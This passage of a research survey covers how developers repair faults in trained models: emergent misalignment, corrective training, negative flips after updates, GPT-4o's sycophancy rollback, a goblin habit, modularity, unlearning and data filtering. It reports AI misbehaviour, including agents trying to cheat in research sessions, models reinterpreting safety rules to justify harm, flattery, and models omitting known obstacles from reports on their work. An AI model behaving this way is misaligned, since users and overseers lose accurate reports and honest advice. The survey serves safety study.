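In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested four ways to stop training on a narrow task from causing broader misalignment. Two penalise the model for moving away from a safe version of itself, either in the probabilities it gives to words or in its internal activations. Another adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights need to change less in that direction. The fourth mixes in examples of ordinary instructions, much like the standard remedy for forgetting. It worked best overall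 when the researchers chose the examples by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. A random sample of old data may therefore protect less well than examples on which an undesired change would be visible.

Li and colleagues compared three documents: one that only stated five rules, one that also explained them, and one that split them into many detailed subrules. Given only the rules, one model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. Both additions also lowered misconduct overall.

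### Well-defined faults

Corrections for faults that are easy to measure have a better record. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents develop corrective training for ten faults, including deception, flattery and weakness against jailbreaks. The agents worked on one fault at a time, typically using three to five public tests for each. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

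Success was measured as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. The average for deception was 85%, equivalent to raising a score from 40 to 91 out of 100. Across the ten faults, the figure ranged from 26% to 96%. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

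Anthropic tried the same approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of the usual alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. Just over 2,000 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that corrective training always stays narrow. But Chen's agents had several tests for each fault, so a correction that fitted only one would have scored poorly. The unseen test also measured the same fault as the others, whereas the audits in Kutasov's experiments covered many kinds of misbehaviour. The faults were well known, and people had already learned to measure them. Anthropic acknowledges that some faults are too rare or too new to have a test, that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody checked, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive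 long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research sessions.

Training has a worse record on broader aims. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* had appeared seven months earlier, so its methods had evidently not solved the problem.

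### Predicting the result

OpenAI offers developers a useful rule of thumb, which is to ask what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. Someone who gives insecure code to unsuspecting customers is probably untrustworthy in other ways, while a teacher who supplies it on request is not. Someone who gives careful ethical advice would probably not commit blackmail.

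The rule predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. It doesn't explain why the same insecure code should affect GPT-4.1 more than twice as often as GPT-4o. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised by how little 10,000 transcripts of good conduct achieved, and Betley and colleagues note that their original result surprised researchers in the field.

For now, developers mostly have to train a model and measure what happened. Kutasov and colleagues recommend forming a hypothesis about the cause, testing it in small experiments, and judging each repair by a test that looks unlike the training data. They then apply the repair to a large run and watch for unexpected changes. A test of this kind loses much of its value once a developer trains on similar examples, so developers need a supply of new tests. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations to look for misconduct in its own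 later models, including Opus 4.8, and in models from five other companies.

Internal measurements could give an earlier warning. OpenAI found that the activity of its misaligned-persona feature distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, and proposed monitoring such features during training. This would help with faults that involve a feature already identified. But the model trained on bad legal information stayed partly misaligned after researchers suppressed the feature, which suggests that other faults could go undetected.

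## Repairs to models already in use, 2014 to 2026

Companies had to maintain machine-learned systems for years before chatbots arrived. *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), written by Google engineers, warned that such systems are quick to build but can be very costly to maintain. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) summed up one reason as a principle: "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

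### One altered input

If a model combines many inputs and the values of one start to follow a different pattern, retraining may change how much the model relies on every other input. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing the training settings or the choice of data.

Changing one input to a model can change the best weights for the others. Suppose a model estimates the outdoor temperature from two thermometers, whose errors are independent and typically the same size, and gives each a weight of 0.5. An engineer replaces the first thermometer with one whose errors are half as large. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the typical errors, so retraining raises the first weight to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.2, even though the second thermometer has not changed.

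The new model's estimates are better on average, but worse on the few mornings when direct sun makes the first thermometer read 5 degrees too high. On those mornings, the old model was off by 2.5 degrees and the new one is off by 4.

Correcting an input can also do harm if nobody retrains the model. Sculley and colleagues point out that a model has probably adapted to any constant error in its inputs. If the first of the original thermometers always read 2 degrees too high, the model would have learned to subtract 1 degree from its average. If a technician then fixed the thermometer, every estimate would be 1 degree too low. Sculley and colleagues suggest using a frozen copy of the old input until someone has fully checked the new one.

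They also describe teams that need a slightly different version of an existing model and train a small second model to correct the first one's output. Other teams may then add corrections to the corrections. Eventually, improving any one model can make the whole system worse, which they call an improvement deadlock. In genetic algorithm terms, the system has reached a local optimum.

The 2015 paper draws on experience and does not measure how much a typical change affects. Taken literally, the principle describes the extreme case of Kauffman's NK model, in which every part depends on every other and one change affects everything. Real updates have smaller effects. They usually leave most correct answers correct, and researchers have counted the ones that become wrong.

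### Negative flips

An update that raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 92% may correct 5% of all its answers and make another 3% wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use the term "negative flips" for cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Someone whose photo software starts mislabelling old pictures will think the update made it worse, even if the software now makes fewer mistakes overall.

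Researchers report the rate of negative flips either as a share of all cases, which is 3% in this example, or as a share of the cases the old model got right, which is 3.3%. If the new model's mistakes had nothing to do with the old one's, the new model would fail on 8% of the cases the old model got right, or 7.2% of all cases. The actual rate is only 3% of all cases, which means that the two models make many of the same mistakes.

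Negative flips occur even when the developer changes nothing on purpose. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the image network ResNet-152 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, as the researchers assume, switching from one copy to the other turns 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong, with no overall gain in accuracy. Retraining a model from the start to repair it is therefore likely to have some side effects unrelated to the repair.

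Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips in small language models with downloadable weights. This is what happened when Qwen3-8B replaced Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Questions the old model got right | Of these, now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
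| Harder mathematics (MATH) | +7.5 | 3,437 | 180 (5.2%) |
| Programming (HumanEval) | +1.2 | 125 | 15 (12.0%) |
| Programming (MBPP) | +2.8 | 296 | 40 (13.5%) |
| Multiple choice in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |

One of the spoiled answers concerns a teacher who gives 5 classes on each weekday and 8 on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who each pay $15. The old model correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. The new one gave $2,925, the total for one weekday plus Saturday.

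The last row of the table represents about 12% of the 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The update must have corrected about 14% to produce a net gain of 2.1 points, so more than a quarter of the results changed even though the average improved only modestly. Some of these changes were probably due to luck. The models had to choose an answer without working through the problem, and the old one was right only about 41% of the time, so some of its right answers may have been guesses. Sheng and Lu found that negative flips on multiple-choice questions were concentrated among answers the old model gave with low confidence. This pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming, so lucky guesses don't explain all the negative flips.

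The rates also vary greatly between updates. Version 0.3 of a Mistral model scored 1.8 points higher on MATH than version 0.2, but it failed 55% of the problems that version 0.2 had answered correctly. These models are all small, and Sheng and Lu tested them without an explicit reasoning phase, so the figures may not apply to the largest models of 2026.

### Keeping the old right answers

Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the two models' outputs, with extra weight on images that the old model had classified correctly. In an experiment with two copies of a smaller image network, negative flips fell from 6.44% of all images to 2.35%, while the new copy's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving those images more weight in ordinary training reduced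 negative flips only to 5.72%.

Companies often adapt a general language model to one task by training a small add-on, which they have to retrain when the general model changes. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found negative flips, cases the old model got right and the updated one gets wrong, even when the add-on's training procedure stayed the same. They trained a new add-on to match the updated model on tokens it already predicted correctly, and to match the old model on the rest. This reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

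Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases in which one wrong answer replaces another. Users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake, so a new one can cause them problems even though accuracy stays the same.

Another option is to keep both models and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu sent it 10% of requests, chosen by signs such as low confidence in the new model's answer. This corrected some errors but lost some answers that only the new model got right. Comparing the two models produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of three trials.

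The training methods need examples with known right answers. Nobody has a complete list of such examples for tone or flattery. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, its release process had no specific test for flattery.

### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the models in ChatGPT. Its staff often tested many small adjustments to training separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that model for release. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

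Changes that OpenAI made to one of its models may together have made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

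Separate tests could miss this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering reply 0.4 higher. With any one of the new signals added, the frank reply still leads by 0.6, and with any two, by 0.2. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training pushes the model toward flattery. Thompson's clamping program had a similar problem with cells that each seemed harmless to clamp alone.

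OpenAI also tested the combined model, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. The user trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also the basis of the new reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

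The repair took place over a few days:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, the fault is clear |
| Late that night | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

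The instruction patch gave OpenAI time to do the rollback carefully. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI says the rollback took a full day because the company had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

OpenAI could roll back the update without knowing what had caused the fault. The old version was already back in use when the company published its longer explanation on 2 May, but it still called its account of the cause an early assessment. The rollback removed the whole update, including any benefit from the changes to memory and data. It restored the previous level of flattery, which was not necessarily zero. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and still planned to change its training methods to reduce it.

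### OpenAI's goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI next investigated a fault that had developed too gradually for a quick rollback. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI staff checked its responses for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

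The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in early 2026. This time, staff found that the word was concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response there as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference, but a third of the mentions came from responses that didn't use it.

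The researchers next examined the rewards. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the researchers tracked it during training, with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though from a much lower level without the instructions. The effects of training on insecure code had spread to unrelated behaviour in a similar way, but in that case researchers had introduced the fault deliberately.

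Later training could then strengthen the habit, because a developer may use a model's own answers as training examples. If rewarded answers mention goblins more often, the examples will too, and the model will mention them even more. Sculley and colleagues had warned about such feedback loops in 2015. When OpenAI searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

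OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's output fell. The withdrawal reduced use of the model in the setting where the habit was strongest, but left its weights unchanged. To prevent the habit in later models, the company removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data.

GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause of the goblin habit. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction, quoted in Willison (2026), never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". For users who wanted the creatures back,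 the company also published a command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from the instructions and then starts Codex. Removing those lines is enough because the habit is still in the weights.

There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed to the habit, including where the word appeared, what the reward favoured and how the habit grew during training. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without it. OpenAI does not report such a test, or any figures for a model trained after the changes. If a later model stopped mentioning goblins, that would not show which change mattered more, because the company changed both the rewards and the data.

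### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 Astra did not report

In November 2026, OpenAI used instructions to reduce a more serious fault. Its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), citing OpenAI's own summary, notes that they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

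Users can see a goblin and complain about it, but a user who doesn't learn that a file was missing may have no reason to suspect a problem. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find this fault or to check whether the instructions still work. Instead, the developer has to set up tasks with known obstacles and count how often the model reports them.

The same update also made the models easier to jailbreak. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, and Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated. The new models were more capable on average, which again hid the behaviour that had got worse.

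### Choosing between a patch, a rollback and removing the cause

These cases involve three kinds of repair:

| | Instruction patch | Rollback | Removing the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | About a day for GPT-4o | Months, if it has to wait for a new model |
| Reach | Only products that include the instruction | Everyone who receives the restored version | Every use of models trained afterwards |
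| Weights | Unchanged, so the fault remains | The old weights return, with their own faults | New weights, in which the fault should be weaker or absent |
| What the developer must know | What the fault looks like | Which earlier version behaved better | Which rewards or data produced the fault |

A rollback works best when the fault is sudden and the developer notices it early. GPT-4o's update was a few days old, and the previous version was ready to use. The models' mentions of goblins, however, had increased over several generations, so restoring a version from before November 2025 would have removed every improvement made since.

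A rollback is an update, so it can also cause negative flips. Few people could have come to depend on the new GPT-4o in four days. After a year, many more would have, including some the developer did not know about. Sculley and colleagues call systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge "undeclared consumers".

Removing the cause of a fault is the most far-reaching repair, but it requires finding the cause in time and recognising it in the data. OpenAI had not found the cause when GPT-5.5's training began, but it could at least search the training data for the word "goblin". No such word identifies reports that omit any mention of a missing file, so finding examples of that fault requires comparing each report with what happened during the task.

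An instruction patch requires the least knowledge, but it can be crude. The patch for GPT-5.5 covers all animals and creatures, although OpenAI had found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. It also relies on the model to identify when a creature is relevant. A patch in Codex doesn't help developers who use the same model in another product with different instructions.

Patches can accumulate like the correction models that the Google engineers described. A developer writes each patch to offset a fault in a particular model, and the next model may not have that fault. The old instruction could then push the new model too far the other way, like the temperature correction that outlasted the faulty thermometer. To check whether a new model still needs a patch, the developer can run the same tests with and without it.

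## Removing the cause in training: filtered data, separable parts and retraining, 2005 to 2026

Instruction patches and weight edits are applied to a finished model, whose parts depend on one another in ways nobody chose. A developer can also act earlier, by making the search produce separable parts or by keeping unwanted material out of the training data. Both approaches require the developer to decide before training what they may later want to change or remove.

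### Modules from changing goals

A search with one fixed goal rarely produces modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009) gives two reasons: non-modular designs are far more numerous than modular ones, and they usually score better. Even a simulation that starts with a modular design soon loses its modularity, because so many possible changes add a connection between modules that one of them almost always raises the score.

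In 2005, Kashtan and Alon found that simulated networks became modular when the goal kept changing but its sub-problems stayed the same. *Facilitated Variation* (2008) studied the same effect in circuits built from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. A string of bits described each circuit's wiring, and the circuit's fitness was the share of all possible inputs for which it gave the right output. One goal was to compute two XORs, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and combine their results with an OR. When this goal stayed fixed, the search produced non-modular circuits, even though the goal divides into three parts.

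Suppose the goal now switches to a version with AND in place of OR. The two goals disagree on 8 of the 16 possible combinations of four inputs, so a circuit that was perfect for the first goal scores only 50% on the second. If the circuit has a separate part for each XOR, a few changes to the last part restore a perfect score, whereas a tangled circuit may need changes throughout. Kashtan and Alon suggest that many such switches guide the population to a region where good designs for each goal are close together, and that modular networks seem to occupy this region.

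### A cost for connections

Changing goals produce modules only if the goals share sub-problems and change often enough. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, obtained modules with a fixed goal by penalising connections. Their networks took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether certain patterns were present on both sides. Fitness was the share of correct answers over all 256 possible images. In half the runs, selection also favoured networks with shorter connections, though this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

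They measured modularity with Q, the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected by chance. If a network divides into two equal halves and 90% of its connections lie within one half or the other, Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with separate left and right modules | 0% | 56% |
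| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The first three rows describe 50 runs of each kind after 25,000 generations. For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues changed the goal for networks that had reached a perfect score. Networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted to the new goal about twenty times as fast as those evolved without one.

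Several controls support their explanation. Modularity also rose when the penalty depended on the number of connections instead of their length, and when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs. Adding a second criterion was not enough by itself to raise modularity. In a separate search of the possible designs, the researchers found networks that performed perfectly at both high and low modularity, so selection for performance alone does not push a population away from low modularity. The perfect networks with the smallest penalty were modular.

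The benefit depends partly on the task. The connection cost still raised modularity, but less, when the networks had to report whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from all eight. The adaptation test measured how quickly a network could switch to a new goal. It differs from a targeted repair because the new goal replaced the old one, and no other behaviours had to be preserved.

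### Two networks that draw the same skull

Most large networks are trained without any such penalty. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that this may leave them badly organised inside even when their outputs are right. Their evidence comes from networks small enough that every neuron's behaviour can be shown as a picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws one image.

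One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. Nobody had set out to breed a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network into layers without changing its calculations. They then trained a second network, with the same structure but random starting weights, to reproduce the image by gradient descent, and its skull looks the same as the original.

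The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some single weights had tidy effects, such as changing the height of the mouth, and the skull usually stayed symmetrical. In the trained copy, changing any weight distorted the image meaninglessly and nearly always broke the symmetry, because the copy had learned the two sides of the face separately.

Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network has several separate mechanisms for what should be one idea, so correcting one leaves the others wrong. "Entangled" means that mechanisms for unrelated things affect one another, so correcting one can change the others. They suspect that something similar happened in GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time.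 Correcting its addition for birds might not have corrected its addition for other things.

Both skull networks came from a search, so search does not always produce a tangle. The experiment does not show why only the copy was tangled. The Picbreeder network had no fixed target, but it also grew gradually from simpler networks, whereas the copy started at full size with random weights. A single image may also do little to make a network learn symmetry as a general rule, whereas a large model is trained on a great many texts that follow the same rules.

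Kumar and colleagues offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis and acknowledge that signs like the poultry error may fade as models grow. Cammarata's evidence that neurons in large models are readable does not settle the question either, because a model could have two separate counting mechanisms, each with readable neurons.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Researchers can also severely limit a language model's connections during training. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

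They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it while every other component stayed fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The one for quotation marks had only nine connections. Disabling a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on that task, which showed that the model needed the circuit.

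Gao and colleagues understood one circuit well enough to predict a fault. To decide whether to close a list with one square bracket or two, a model estimated how deeply the list was nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, less than a single bracket among 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues did not try to repair the fault, but they could explain it well enough to know which step to change. People who repair trained networks seldom have such an explanation.

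Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think training a leading model this way will remain infeasible, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so anyone changing a weight to repair one circuit would still have to check the others.

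### Sending chosen knowledge to removable weights

A cheaper approach leaves most of the network alone and isolates only what the developer expects to remove. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network learn from which examples. In the simplest form, the ordinary training step gains one extra factor:

new w = w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

Here m is 1 if the weight may learn from the current example and 0 if it may not. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, use this form to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia:

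1. Reserve some attention heads and neurons in each layer for biology.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, update only the reserved weights.
3. When it trains on text labelled as something else, set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. Train normally on text with no clear label.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

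Routing is useful when labels are incomplete, because a developer who could label all the biology in the training data could simply leave it out. Cloud and colleagues sent what a model learned about the word "California" to a single position in its residual stream, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position. They call this absorption, and suggest it happens because once the chosen weights help to predict related text, other weights have less error left to learn from.

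Deleting a separable part can also harm the rest of the model. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a few neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. Loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text. They then trained the model briefly on general text, then on two virology documents to see how much knowledge came back. Afterward, loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text. The deletion had removed some knowledge of virology, but the model needed further training to recover from the side effects.

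Later versions worked better. Shilov and colleagues estimate that their version slows the learning of general knowledge by 6%. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The owner can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 possible combinations. In tests of five combinations, the model performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered data, using a fifth of the computation.

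They also tried labelling only half the training data. They measured how much ordinary training it would take to reach the same performance on a removed subject. The model with its modules switched off performed like an unfiltered model after 60% of its training, while the model trained on filtered data performed like one after 85%. Even the better result is far from complete removal of the subject, partly because a model that can predict general text can also predict some technical text.

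Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and their method's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size. They do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Their modules make it easy to remove a subject that someone chose to isolate, but do not particularly help with unexpected faults.

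### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Developers who did not isolate a subject in advance can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons suggested that most of the methods they tested only hide it. A more direct test is to train the model on the subject again and see how quickly it recovers. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text a model needed before it matched one that had never lost the subject:

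| How the model lost its biology | Text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Routing biology to reserved weights and deleting them | 92 million |

Unlearning can look stronger than it is if the tester retrains the model with badly chosen settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of several well-known unlearning methods prevented the model from relearning knowledge related to biological weapons when the researchers tried a wide enough range of learning rates (the step length η).

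### Models that never read the text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared the two approaches on a larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biological topics that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first searched every document for words from a list. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of these words, about 8% of the data. In the other version, a small classifier checked some of these documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

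The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions about the dangerous topics. The researchers then trained them on 305 million tokens of text about those topics, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given the best existing safeguards after training. They also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, soon stopped working. A customer who adapts a model to a harmless task could therefore undo such a safeguard by accident.

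Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article could lose one medical sentence and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

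Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. For medicine, this contradicts the concern that a model might need to know a subject in order to refuse questions about it.

O'Brien's filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences worked well together, but neither could withstand an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filters also discard useful material. According to Shilov and colleagues, when O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

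Removing every relevant document does not determine how fast a model could learn the subject later. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves this and gives an example in which some of a model's attention weights were rescaled without new data or training. After 293 further updates, the rescaled model reached 69.3% accuracy on the training examples, compared with 58.5% without rescaling. *DETER* (2026) reports that filtering out a subject and actively suppressing it during pretraining makes it substantially harder to learn afterwards than filtering alone.

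These experiments all concern knowledge, which usually comes from recognisable documents. Flattery is harder to filter, because a model can learn it from replies that each look helpful on their own.

### What retraining costs

A developer who knows which data or reward caused a fault can retrain the model without it, which removes the cause instead of counteracting its effects. O'Brien's experiment shows this clearly because the models trained on filtered and unfiltered data had the same structure and amount of training. OpenAI found its goblin reward too late to retrain GPT-5.5 without it.

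The main cost is computation. A common estimate for training is six operations per weight per token, which gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

for each of O'Brien's models. By the same estimate, training one of them from the start takes about 1,800 times as much computation as retraining it on 305 million tokens of dangerous text. That retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. At the same speed, the two processors would need three and a half years to train the model from the start. These models are small by current standards, and Roland and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive to train several versions of a leading model.

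The methods that prepare for removal vary widely in what they add to this bill:

| Method | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | Under 1% of training computation |
| Routing biology to reserved weights | About 6% slower learning of general knowledge |
| One model with four removable modules | About the same training computation as one ordinary model, with slightly more weights in use |
| Five separately filtered models | Five times the training computation |
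| Weight-sparse models | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for similar ability |

The order of the training data can also reduce the amount of retraining needed. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text and then made separate copies, each with further training on one sensitive subject. The copies did nearly as well as separately filtered models. A developer who adds sensitive material last and saves the model beforehand can therefore drop that material later without repeating the whole training run.

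### A retrained model is a new model

Retraining also produces a different design, which may have new faults. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual tests but may behave differently in use.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose it predicts a disease from two signs in an X-ray, multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. In one hospital, patients always have both signs or neither. If both signs are present the right output is 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 are perfect. Gradient descent changes the two weights by equal amounts here, so any difference between their starting values remains:

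| | Starting weights | Trained weights | Output when both signs are present | Output when only the first is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training run | 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Second training run | −0.1 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |

Both models are perfect on new patients from the same hospital. At another hospital, some patients have only the first sign, and the models give opposite results for them if any output above 0.5 counts as positive. More patients from the first hospital would not help to choose between the models, because every patient there has both signs or neither.

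Yan and colleagues' two equally accurate copies of an image network are a larger example of this problem. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring it by training a set of deliberately different models that all fit the data. The more such models there are, the less the data determines what a model learns. The paper concludes that ordinary training cannot guarantee good behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of data, and that the developer has to supply more information about the task.

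Someone retraining a model to remove a fault therefore needs to repeat every test the old model passed and add tests on unusual cases where equally good models are likely to differ. Training several copies and choosing among them may also be worthwhile, as Thompson could choose among the variants in his final population. For a large model, each extra copy takes as much compute to train as the first.

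### Debugging or retraining, by type of fault

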